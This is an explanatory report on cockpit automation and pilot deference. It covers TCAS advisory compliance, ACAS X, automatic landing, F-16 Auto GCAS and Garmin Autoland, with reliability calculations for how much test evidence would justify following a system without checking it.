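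Monitoring also found that pilots were responding incorrectly to one spoken advisory, "adjust vertical speed, adjust". *TCAS II version 7.1* reports that many climbed or descended faster when they should have reduced their vertical speed. Version 7.1 replaced those words with "level off, level off", and the FAA expected it to improve how the system reverses its advisories when two aircraft are both climbing or both descending. Standards bodies approved it in 2008, but Europe did not require it on all the aircraft concerned until December 2015. Pilots therefore had to obey a system with known faults for years. This was still reasonable if crews could not reliably recognise a faulty advisory and usually did worse by improvising.

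### How often pilots follow advisories

Pilots did not always follow advisories, even after they were required to. Drozdowski and Michalski report in *What's Going On Up There?* that EUROCONTROL analysed radar data from nine million flight hours and found that pilots followed only 38% of advisories. In 58% of cases, they either did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, puts the share of opposite manoeuvres at 34%, based on 12 months of data over the core of Europe.

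The analysts judged whether pilots had followed an advisory from the aircraft's movement on radar, including whether it reached the required vertical speed, so a pilot who started to climb promptly but too gently could be counted as not following it. According to FlightGlobal, about half of pilots did not reach the required speed after a "climb" or "descend" advisory, even with a generous margin. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that most pilots chose to disobey.

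Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after an advisory, although pilots still failed to fly almost a third of advisories correctly. But compliance with "climb" and "descend" advisories did not show this improvement, and never exceeded 30% however long the advisories lasted.

The most worrying result is that some pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction to the advisory. They did so for 22% of "climb" and "descend" advisories, so other kinds of advisory must account for the higher overall figure. Some of these pilots may have been about to level off at an assigned altitude and thought the advisory unnecessary. TCAS measures how fast an aircraft is climbing but has no information about where the pilot plans to stop.

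Pilots' measured compliance can depend heavily on how compliance is defined. In a simulator study, *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of an advisory's duration, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. A crew that responds late or briefly strays outside the required range can comply for most of an advisory's duration without complying fully.

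EUROCONTROL's radar analysis, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, cannot show why pilots departed from the advice and leaves that question to separate research. An estimate based on pilots' own reports puts the share of advice not followed at about 11%, lower than the radar data indicate. The difference could arise because pilots who respond weakly or late believe they have complied, or because pilots are reluctant to report departures from the advice.

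Gaps in training are one likely cause of non-compliance. *TCAS RA Survey* found that training covered advisories to climb or descend through the other aircraft's altitude only about 30% of the time, although these are perhaps the hardest to obey. About 5% of the pilots involved in cases of non-compliance had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, a training programme improved compliance, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

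Some crews receive no instruction to follow because their TCAS is out of service or set to issue only traffic advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) report that several aircraft a day fly in core European airspace in one of these states. On average, about 50 aircraft a day were in traffic-advisory-only mode for longer than the rules allow.

How much this reduces safety is uncertain. EUROCONTROL acknowledged that its study was not well suited to measuring the effect directly, though it found cases in which a correct response would have mattered. Many advisories concern aircraft that would have missed each other anyway, so a wrong response usually has no visible consequence and teaches pilots little about the danger. IATA's *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material* describes TCAS as a last-resort safety net that needs an immediate and correct response, but the radar evidence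 shows that designers cannot assume pilots will respond that way.

### When the autopilot flies the advisory

On most aircraft, a pilot follows an advisory by disconnecting the autopilot and changing the pitch until the vertical-speed needle leaves a red band. Airbus has automated this step. The autopilot flies the advisory if it is on, and if it is off, the flight director shows the pilot how to fly the advisory. 50skyshades' *risks from in flight pilot error persist* reports that Airbus put this function on its A380 and A350 partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly.

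The function moves the pilot from in the loop to on the loop, because the aircraft now climbs or descends unless the pilot intervenes. The pilot still has to check that the aircraft responds correctly, watch for a stall or terrain, tell the controller, and take over if something goes wrong.

Automating the manoeuvre takes little choice away from the pilot, because the rules had already removed almost all of it. The argument for automation is therefore stronger here than for a diversion, where the hard part is deciding what to do. But a pilot who is monitoring the automation can still interfere. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, flying advisories automatically increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced the time in compliance when the advisory was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. This may be because pilots intervened when the aircraft headed towards the traffic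 they were trying to avoid. If so, an airline that adds the function would still need to train crews for that manoeuvre.

Airbus also offers a function that prevents some advisories in busy airspace. If a traffic advisory sounds as the aircraft approaches its assigned altitude, the function makes the aircraft level off more gradually, so TCAS is less likely to predict a collision. This reduces needless advisories that could lead pilots to doubt the system.

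### ACAS X

The FAA has led development of ACAS X, a successor to TCAS II. TCAS II follows rules its designers wrote for when to alert and which way to send each aircraft. For ACAS X, the designers instead specify how bad each outcome would be, and a computer works out in advance which advisory leads to the least bad outcome on average.

The calculation describes an encounter by the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time left before the aircraft come close horizontally, and any advisory already showing. A probabilistic model estimates how these may change over the next second, given that pilots can respond late and aircraft can manoeuvre unexpectedly. The calculation assigns a very large penalty to a near-collision and small penalties to issuing an alert and to changing an advisory after the crew has started to follow it.

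The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, when the outcome is known, and works backwards one second at a time. For each situation *s*, the lowest expected penalty is *J*(*s*) = min over *a* of [*c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *J*(*s*′)]. Here *a* is an advisory (or none), *c* is its immediate penalty, and *P* is the probability that the next situation will be *s*′. The results go into a large table. In flight, the equipment estimates which situations the aircraft may be in, weights the table's entries by how likely each situation is, and selects the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

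Suppose the designers give a near-collision a penalty of 1 and an alert a penalty of 0.01. An alert is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. If they double the penalty for an alert, the reduction must exceed two points. The computer calculates when to alert, but the designers decide how many needless alerts to accept to prevent one near-collision when they set the penalties.

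Developers' simulations have indicated that ACAS X can reduce both collision risk and unnecessary alerts compared with TCAS II. A designer could reduce either one alone just by moving the alert threshold, so reducing both is more impressive. However, the benefit depends on the encounters in the model and on how pilots respond. A simulation in which every pilot reacts correctly within five seconds does not match the pilot responses that EUROCONTROL measured.

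Standards bodies in the United States and Europe published requirements for the airliner version of ACAS X in 2018, but most airliners in 2026 still use TCAS II. ACAS X uses the same kinds of advisory as TCAS II, so it leaves the pilot's task largely unchanged. Its table is computed from a stated model and stated penalties, so it isn't a trained model in the usual sense. Engineers can look up any entry, though the table is too large for anyone to read through. Researchers have also compressed the table for ACAS Xu, a version for drones, into neural networks.

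### What made obedience reasonable

The strongest reason for the rule is coordination. A pilot might occasionally have a better idea than TCAS, but the other aircraft's crew has no way of knowing about it. When both crews follow TCAS, each can predict what the other aircraft will do, which is valuable even if the advice is not the best available. This reason applies to few other cockpit decisions.

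The short time available and the difficulty of judging another aircraft by eye strengthen the case for requiring pilots to follow TCAS. A crew has about 35 seconds, including the five that TCAS allows for reacting, which is too little time to weigh options as it would with FOR-DEC. The BFU noted that pilots cannot reliably judge another aircraft's altitude or direction on a dark night, and the 747's captain misjudged the DC-10 even in daylight. TCAS measures distance and altitude every second.

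TCAS II also has a narrow task. It gives only vertical instructions, and its designers limited the conditions under which it is meant to work. On the Tupolev, for example, it issued no resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground in a descent, or below 1,100 feet in a climb. Terrain warnings took priority over resolution advisories if both sounded at once. Pilots therefore do not have to obey collision advice where the designers expected it to be unsafe.

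Engineers could also test that narrow task thoroughly, because radar records many real encounters and a simulator can replay variations of them. Even so, monitoring found the weak reversal logic and the confusing spoken advisory only after the system was in service. This history supports requiring pilots to follow the advisories and continuing to monitor the system, more than it supports a rule that relies on tests before approval.

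The reasons for following TCAS II that concern time, visibility and coordination would apply equally to a trained model doing the same job. Two aircraft can coordinate using different software as long as both keep to the directions they have exchanged. But the evidence for TCAS II would not transfer to the new model. Engineers could find the faulty reversal rule in TCAS II, rewrite it and test the change. Retraining a model to correct one kind of encounter might alter its behaviour in others, so engineers would have to test them all again.

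Most proposed cockpit assistants do a different job from collision-avoidance systems. A crew choosing a diversion airport usually has minutes to decide, must weigh many considerations and may have information that the software lacks, such as how many other flights are heading for Hanover. The crew can also reject the recommended airport without interfering with another crew's attempt to avoid a collision.

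## When has a system been allowed to act without asking the pilot?

On most aircraft, the pilot flies the manoeuvre that TCAS calls for. Three other systems take the controls close to the ground, where a mistake could kill everyone on board. One lands airliners in fog, another pulls fighters out of dives, and the third lands a light aircraft if its pilot collapses. Like TCAS, all three follow rules that engineers wrote. Their histories show what evidence regulators and the US Air Force accepted before allowing these systems to take control.

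### Landing without sight of the runway

Automatic landing came out of British military research at the Blind Landing Experimental Unit, whose work a former member recalls in *The development of Automatic Landing*. *Blind Landing*, by the unit's superintendent, Charnley, describes an early version with a single channel (one set of equipment). The instrument landing system (ILS), a standard radio beam, guided the aircraft for most of the approach. The last part needed more accuracy, so the system then used the magnetic field of a cable on the ground and a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a signal off the surface.

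The aviation minister told Parliament that the automatic landing system had made more than 10,000 safe landings by December 1962 (Hansard, 1962). The Royal Air Force was starting to use it on bombers and transports, and the minister was discussing a version for two airliners, the Trident and the VC10. He did not say how many landings had gone wrong or how often a pilot had stepped in, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from his total.

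Britain and France then extended the automatic system's authority in opposite orders. Britain began with the flare, in which the aircraft raises its nose just before touchdown to land gently. Britain's Air Registration Board approved automatic flares on the Trident on 3 June 1965. *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965) reported that 80 passengers arriving at Heathrow a week later were the first to experience one in scheduled service. The weather was fair, so the pilots could see the runway and take over.

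In September 1964, France approved the Caravelle for automatic approaches in poor visibility, but only down to 50 feet, where the pilot had to take over and land by hand. Crews could make automatic flares on training flights but not with passengers, according to *The first autoland in commercial service?*, a thread on a pilots' forum. Another thread there, *Trident autoland*, says that by early 1967 the Caravelle had made 10,000 automatic approaches, 3,500 of them with an automatic touchdown. In the United States, the FAA had certified an automatic landing system for the Boeing 707 by 1965, according to *The Boeing/Bendix Automatic Landing System for the 707 Aircraft* (1965).

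The British sequence let engineers build up a record of landings while a pilot could still see well enough to correct a mistake. The French sequence allowed flights in poor weather sooner, but the pilot had to take over about four seconds before landing.

Regulators lowered the Trident's weather limits over the next ten years. The table gives the traditional international categories with the dates from *Trident autoland*. At the decision height, the pilot must go around unless they can see enough of the runway or its lights to continue.

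| Category | Decision height | Minimum visibility along the runway | Trident approved for automatic landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 100 feet | 300 metres | February 1968 |
| IIIA | Below 100 feet, or none | 175 metres | May 1972 |
| IIIB | Below 50 feet, or none | 50 metres | 1975 |

The pilot becomes less useful as a backup as visibility falls, so the equipment needs backups of its own. Standards for Category III require double or triple redundancy in the autopilots, altimeters and navigation equipment, according to The Air Current, an aviation news site. If a system has only two channels, a disagreement shows that one has failed but not which one, so the system has to disconnect and hand over to the pilot. A system with three channels can disregard the one that disagrees with the other two and finish the landing.

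Crews use an alert height, often 100 or 200 feet, on aircraft whose automatic landing system can keep working after a failure. If one of the system's channels fails above that height, they go around. If it fails below, they let the landing continue, because the remaining equipment can complete it and a sudden takeover in fog would be more dangerous. The pilots can still disconnect the autopilot or order a go-around. Airlines need specific approval for these landings, and their crews must train for them.

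Automatic landing has an operational domain, the stated conditions under which it is designed and approved to work, and these include what other aircraft on the airfield are doing. In November 2011, a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 ran off the runway in Munich during an automatic landing after a departing aircraft disturbed the radio beam guiding it. The controllers were not applying the extra spacing that protects the beam in low visibility.

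### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns or lose track of which way is up, and then fly a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for three-quarters of F-16 deaths, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The laboratory, NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, to prevent these crashes. It combines satellite navigation with a digital map of the terrain and predicts where the aircraft is going. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot.

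Earlier equipment only warned the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that this equipment tended to give false alarms and could not help an unconscious pilot, and that a conscious pilot might misunderstand the warning or fly the wrong escape maneuver.

An automatic system can also wait longer than a warning system before acting. A fighter diving towards flat ground at 450 knots and an angle of 30 degrees loses about 380 feet every second. A 5-g pull-up would use roughly 600 feet, ignoring the time needed to build up the pull. A warning that allowed the pilot two seconds to react would have to sound at about 1,400 feet, while an automatic recovery could start near 600. A pilot who meant to pull out at 1,000 feet would therefore get a needless warning, but the automatic system would not interfere.

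The designers ranked three rules for Auto GCAS:

1. **Do no harm.** The recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable, and the pilot must be able to intervene, according to *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025).
2. **Do not impede.** The system must not take over when the pilot has the situation in hand.
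3. **Avoid collision.**

Putting the system's purpose, preventing crashes, last makes sense because needless recoveries could easily outnumber the saves, just as false alerts can outnumber true ones when a hazard is rare. Pilots can also switch the system off, which removes its protection. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS introduction* explains that the system does nothing unless it can determine with certainty both that there is danger and that it would help. The ranking therefore accepts some crashes that an earlier recovery might have prevented.

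To find out what pilots would count as a nuisance, the developers had them fly towards terrain in different conditions and pull up at their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Earlier projects had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but this one used time. Auto GCAS has to act within the "nuisance budget", which is the time between the moment when pilots stop regarding a recovery as premature and the last moment when a full recovery would clear the ground.

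A 1998 programme flew more than 350 test manoeuvres. A later project, which preceded fielding, made 103 test flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that this project made more than 2,000 automatic recoveries. Engineers changed the system after 2010 to protect against more crashes and reduce nuisance activations.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on F-16s in 2014. It has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots by an older Air Force Research Laboratory count, or 12 aircraft and 13 pilots according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. In May 2016, a pilot from an allied air force lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre, and the system rolled the aircraft upright and recovered it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*.

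That save is easy to believe because the pilot could do nothing. Other cases require judging what a conscious pilot would have done next. For the F-22, which has a different version of the system, the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves and Lockheed Martin only one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. Lyons and colleagues describe the often-quoted figure of 98% as the share of past crashes that the design should prevent, which is different from a success rate in service.

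### What fighter pilots thought of it

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots who knew the system well. The pilots' trust depended most on the system's ability to avoid false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests and a pair of arrows on the head-up display that move towards each other as a recovery approaches. The recovery manoeuvre also helped them trust the system, because it is the same wings-level pull-up that pilots learn.

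The researchers also worried that pilots would trust the system too much. A pilot who expects Auto GCAS to prevent any crash might fly lower or more aggressively, and might even use the arrows to judge how close to the ground they can get. This would undermine the safety case, which assumes that pilots fly as they did without the system.

After Auto GCAS entered service, researchers surveyed 142 operational F-16 pilots and linked their trust in it to personal factors, what they had learned about the system and the situations they faced. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a plan to follow operational pilots for four years. Surveys and interviews can explain why pilots leave the system on, but they are weak evidence of whether the system makes pilots reckless. Flight recordings from before and after its introduction would be better.

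### Emergency landing in light aircraft

Unlike the other two systems, Garmin Autoland also chooses where to land. This is close to the automatic diversion in the example of the airliner with one engine shut down, but Garmin designed Autoland for flights where no pilot is able to fly.

A pilot or passenger can start Emergency Autoland with a button. It can also start by itself after erratic flying or an automatic emergency descent, but in both cases it first checks whether the pilot responds, according to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, lists prolonged pilot inactivity as another trigger.

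Once active, Autoland holds the wings level, or climbs if terrain is near, while it chooses a destination. It considers runway length, distance, terrain, weather and fuel (Ryan, 2026, *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*). It then flies there, announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine.

The idea for Garmin's automatic landing system came from a 1999 accident in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure and flew on for hours with an unresponsive crew before crashing, killing the golfer Payne Stewart and five others. The Air Current reports that Garmin began test flights in 2014 and made its first fully automatic landing in 2016. The FAA certified the system in 2020 after extensive flight tests and an analysis of its failure modes.

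Garmin did not have to meet every standard for airline automatic landing, including the usual target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It argued that a flight without a pilot would probably end in a crash anyway. The FAA and EASA broadly agreed, but neither Garmin nor the FAA has disclosed which requirements the regulators relaxed.

The argument depends heavily on the pilot being unable to fly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an emergency system lands safely 95 times in 100. If an untrained passenger would succeed 10 times in 100, the system is clearly worth using. But if two healthy pilots would succeed 9,999 times in 10,000, handing control to the system raises the risk of a crash from 0.01% to 5%. Pilots who watch closely could rescue some of the failures, but only if they know what to watch for. Autoland's true reliability may be much higher than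 95%.

### The Colorado landing

Autoland was first used from activation to landing in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. Autoland took over, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, broadcast "pilot incapacitation" on the way and landed the plane safely.

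The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, disputes this. According to its statement in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the pilots put on oxygen masks immediately, and the system engaged by itself. They then chose to leave it on because they were in cloud and icing over mountains, did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and had to keep all of the automation or none of it. The company says they monitored the landing and were ready to take over.

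Radio evidence supports the claim that at least one pilot was conscious. AIN, a business-aviation news service, quotes another pilot who heard someone on the King Air report the pressure loss through what sounded like an oxygen mask. The Air Current describes a recording in which a crew member said they could transmit only on the emergency frequency.

Garmin confirmed the activation and the successful landing, and one of its executives later discussed what the company could learn from conscious pilots using the system. The FAA told FlightGlobal that it was investigating and that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. No investigator appears to have published a finding on the crew's condition. The evidence therefore favours the operator's account that the pilots were not incapacitated, but only the operator has explained why they left Autoland on.

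The crew may have deferred to the system even before it took control. The FAA says that after an emergency descent, Autoland activates if the pilots don't respond to a check. If it worked that way here, the pilots either missed the check or chose not to respond. They also had time to reconsider, since one broadcast announced the landing 19 minutes in advance.

The aircraft's flight manual supplement limits Autoland to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation". The FAA told The Air Current that a partially incapacitated pilot may also use it. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* describes Autoland as suitable for other emergencies, but the approved manual is more authoritative. Buffalo River relied on the captain's right to depart from the rules in an emergency.

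Even if the choice was reasonable, the pilots were supervising a system Garmin had not designed to be supervised. Autoland cannot go around, for example, and the supplement does not mention this. Garmin had worried more about frightened passengers touching the controls than about what a conscious pilot would want to know or change.

Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but the Colorado landing was still its only recorded use in a real emergency. One successful landing is too little evidence to estimate how often the system would fail.

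### When a capable pilot is available

| | Airline automatic landing | Auto GCAS on the F-16 | Garmin Autoland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The crew selects it | A predicted crash that leaves no time to wait | A button, or signs that the pilot is not responding |
| Evidence before wider authority | Thousands of landings, with weather limits lowered in steps | More than 2,000 automatic recoveries in tests | Flight tests and analysis of failures |
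| What the pilot can do | Disconnect it or go around | Override it or switch it off | Switch it off, but not direct part of it |
| What limits its authority | Weather, equipment, crew training and the airport | It acts only at the last moment, then hands back control | Approval only for emergencies in which the pilot is incapacitated |
| Condition of the pilot | Alert, but may be unable to see the runway | Unconscious, disoriented or out of time | Assumed unable to fly |

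The last row suggests that people accept automatic action when the human alternative is absent or too slow. This explanation fits Auto GCAS well, and it fits Autoland as Garmin certified it. Even with Autoland, though, the human alternative is only probably absent. In 2024, a passenger safely landed another King Air after its pilot's cardiac arrest, according to AIN's *NTSB* (2026).

The history of automatic landing fits the pattern less well. The Trident made its first automatic flare with passengers in fair weather, when its pilots could easily have landed by hand. Regulators could allow it partly because a capable pilot was there to correct a mistake. Engine control is a clearer counter-example. On many aircraft, computers manage fuel flow and power throughout the flight because they do it more consistently than pilots, who once did much of this themselves. Autopilots that fly collision-avoidance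 advisories also act while two capable pilots are watching.

The explanation also fails in the other direction, because people do not always accept automation where humans respond slowly. Airliners have terrain warnings but generally no automatic ground-collision avoidance. According to an assessment hosted by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, engineers see no reason why the technology could not work on airliners, but pilots insist on having final authority.

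Automatic recovery also raises technical problems in airliners. An airliner cannot perform the 5-g pull-up a fighter uses, because its structure is normally designed for about half that load and some passengers may not be wearing seat belts. It would have to start a gentler recovery earlier, which makes false activations harder to avoid. False satellite positions already cause false terrain warnings, and they could make an automatic system climb when there is no mountain. Designers would have to meet the "do no harm" requirement before they could claim much credit for avoiding collisions.

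A better test is whether the system's action is likely to turn out better than what the person actually on board would do or fail to do. A system passes this test more easily when there is no pilot than when there is a capable one, unless that pilot can reliably catch the system's mistakes. Boeing's MCAS appeared to pass because its safety case assumed that pilots would catch its mistakes within seconds.

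Conscious pilots may well use Autoland again. The Air Current compares it with the parachute that Cirrus fits to its light aircraft. Pilots have criticised others for using the parachute when they might have landed normally, but its use has become accepted, and Cirrus credits it with saving 270 lives. If using Autoland becomes accepted in the same way, evidence that it is safer than having no pilot able to fly will no longer be enough to justify its use. Reliable Robotics is developing an autopilot for every phase of a normal flight in the Cessna Caravan, and is designing it to meet the existing automatic-landing standards as well as the safety requirements for small aircraft.

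## How much evidence would justify deferring to a system?

A pilot who defers to a system loses the chance to correct its mistakes, but also avoids overriding good advice with a worse decision. Whether deferring makes sense depends on how common and how harmful uncorrected system mistakes are compared with bad overrides by pilots. The case for deferring gets stronger as the system's mistakes become rarer, but it also becomes harder to show how rare they are.

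### When a veto helps

Suppose a diversion assistant gives wrong advice with probability *p*. When the advice is wrong, the pilot catches and corrects it with probability *c*. When the advice is right, the pilot replaces it with something worse with probability *o*. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the pilot's veto helps only if *p* × *c* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *o*.

With invented but plausible values of 0.6 for *c* and 0.005 for *o*, the veto slightly reduces errors if the assistant is wrong once in 100 cases, because it corrects 0.0060 errors per case and adds 0.00495. If the assistant is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the veto increases errors, because it corrects only 0.0006 per case and still adds about 0.005.

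| Per 100,000 decisions | Assistant wrong 1 time in 100 | Assistant wrong 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions if the pilot always follows the advice | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors the veto repairs | 600 | 60 |
| Errors the veto adds | 495 | 500 |
| Wrong decisions with the veto | 895 | 540 |

With these values, the veto stops helping when the assistant is wrong in fewer than about 1 case in 121. In general, the break-even error rate is *o* ÷ (*c* + *o*), so the veto is worth keeping even with a very accurate system if the pilot rarely overrides correct advice.

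The students in Skitka's study give a rough idea of real values. They corrected about 47% of their aid's errors and replaced about 6% of its correct answers with wrong ones, which puts the break-even point near 11%, just below the aid's actual error rate of 12%. Airline pilots presumably do better on both counts, but nobody seems to have measured *c* and *o* together for a cockpit assistant. Measuring *o* alone would take thousands of decisions if it is as low as 0.005.

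The two mistakes seldom do equal harm. Rejecting a good airport for another adequate one may delay the flight by half an hour, while accepting one whose runway is too short may kill people. Each side of the comparison should therefore be multiplied by the harm it involves. If the assistant is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the veto reduces expected harm when following bad advice does more than about 8.3 times as much harm as overriding good advice.

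Collision avoidance is different because overriding a correct advisory can be as deadly as following a wrong one. Radar records also show pilots moving opposite to advisories, which suggests that *o* can be far above 0.005, even if some of those moves were harmless. This strengthens the case for following collision avoidance advisories.

### Why a pilot may miss the system's worst errors

The calculation treats *c* as a fixed number, but *c* depends on which cases the system gets wrong. Suppose 99% of diversions are easy. In those, the assistant is wrong once in 10,000 cases, and the pilot would recognise the right answer 95% of the time. In the other 1%, the assistant is wrong once in 10 cases, and the pilot would recognise the right answer only 30% of the time. Overall, the pilot would recognise the right answer in about 94% of diversions but catch only about 36% of the assistant's errors,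 because most of those errors occur in the hard cases.

Software engineers met the same problem when they tried to protect systems by having separate teams write several versions of a program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that an input that makes one version fail is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams never communicate. Knight and Leveson ran each of 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent (Butler and Finelli, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, 1993).

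A designer therefore can't multiply the system's error rate by the pilot's usual miss rate to get the risk. If two safeguards each fail once in 100,000 hours, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent. The true rate might be once in 10 million hours, and as Butler and Finelli point out, a century of testing would probably not reveal the difference.

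Pilots and software don't always find the same cases hard. A crew may hear other flights asking for Hanover on the radio, so *c* could be high for errors an assistant makes because it has no traffic data. But in the simulated Hamburg closure, most pilots who saw recommendations also overlooked the traffic. To get a realistic value of *c*, experimenters should therefore use errors the system has made, since invented ones may be easier to spot.

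### How many cases a test needs

If a system's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it handles *n* cases without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*, so after *n* cases without a mistake, a tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

Applied to the veto example, with *c* still 0.6 and *o* still 0.005, this gives the number of correct recommendations in a row that would justify following the assistant without checking it:

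| Harm of following wrong advice, compared with overriding good advice | Error rate at which the veto stops helping | Correct cases in a row for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 in 121 | 360 |
| 10 times | 1 in 1,200 | 3,600 |
| 100 times | 1 in 12,000 | 36,000 |
| 1,000 times | 1 in 120,000 | 360,000 |

A serious test programme could meet the requirements in the first two rows, particularly if an airline can add shadow operation, in which the system runs on live flights without affecting them. However, the assistant is likely to pass only if its error rate is well below the break-even rate. For a 90% chance of getting through 360 cases without a mistake, its error rate would have to be about 1 in 3,400.

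These figures show only whether the pilot's check improves on the system alone, not whether the system is safe enough to fly with. To judge safety, regulators of large airliners set targets according to how much harm a failure could do. A major failure noticeably reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload. A hazardous failure could seriously injure or kill a few people on board, and a catastrophic one would usually destroy the aircraft.

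| Effect of the failure | Target rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Below 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | Below 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | Below 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

A single failure during the catastrophic test would raise the requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion.

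Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even if each aircraft in a fleet of 1,000 had just one critical system, and that system met the strictest target, the fleet would still have about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years. An airliner has many critical systems, so a much looser target would mean regular crashes.

The systems that already act without pilot approval had far less test evidence than this. Even if all 10,000 automatic landings that Britain had counted by 1962 were flawless, they would only show a failure rate below about 1 in 3,300. The equivalent bound for Auto GCAS, based on more than 2,000 test recoveries, is about 1 in 700. That evidence was persuasive for cases where a pilot was about to hit the ground, but would be a poor basis for letting the same system interrupt normal airline flights.

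### Attempts to get round the limit

Butler and Finelli at NASA considered several ways to shorten the test. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of 10 billion hours between failures. One copy of the system would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

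They also examined reliability growth models, which use the failures found so far to predict how reliable a program will be after engineers fix the next bug. They fitted such a model to six experimental programs and extended it to the required failure rate. Finding the last bug that kept a program from reaching that rate would alone have taken 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Butler and Finelli found one exception that matters for cockpit advice. A system that flight crews rarely consult makes few decisions per flight hour, so it needs fewer test cases to meet an hourly reliability target. If it makes one decision a month and a computer can test each decision in a tenth of a second, about 14 million cases would be enough, and the test would take 16 days. A diversion assistant looks like this kind of system. But the test would require 14 million realistic emergencies and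 the right answer to each, and Butler and Finelli warned that judging the answers often takes longer than producing them.

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as results arrive. For an assessor with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure has a *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*) chance of running for another *t* hours without failure. A billion failure-free hours would give only an even chance of a billion more. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another million is about 0.1%.

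An assessor who already has good reasons to trust a system needs less testing, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini describe an assessor who wants a median time to first failure of a million hours but will test for only 1,000. That assessor has to believe the million-hour figure more or less from the start.

Later work tries to make those starting beliefs better reflect what the assessor knows. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, ask the assessor for only a few rough probabilities, such as the chance that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. They then use the full set of beliefs that gives the worst result for the system while still agreeing with those probabilities.

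In one example, the assessor wants to be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 cases correctly. If the assessor starts by believing that all failure rates are equally likely, 4,602 successes are enough. The cautious method requires between about 39,000 and 47,000. If the software fails once, the first total rises to about 9,200 and the second to between 52,000 and 63,000. If the assessor's rough beliefs don't separate adequate software from slightly inadequate software, no number of later successes can make up for that one failure.

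Both calculations assume that test cases are independent, which flights often aren't. A thousand automatic landings in fair weather on one runway are closer to one test repeated than to a thousand different tests. Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes an extreme case in which the prior evidence is weak and further successes make a cautious assessor less confident. Roughly speaking, a long run of successes may in that case be stronger evidence that the tests are alike than that the software is good.

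Bayesian methods help show how much of a safety claim rests on testing and how much on prior belief, but they don't remove the need for evidence. Salako and Muhammad still say that demonstrating ultra-high reliability is often infeasible.

### Why regulators do not count software failures

Aviation regulators largely avoid this problem by not asking for a measured failure rate for software. Engineers estimate how often sensors, wires and computers break, and combine those rates to check whether the aircraft meets its targets. Software fails because of mistakes that are in it from the first flight, not because it wears out. Littlewood and Strigini accordingly quote the 10⁻⁹ target for airliners as excluding software faults.

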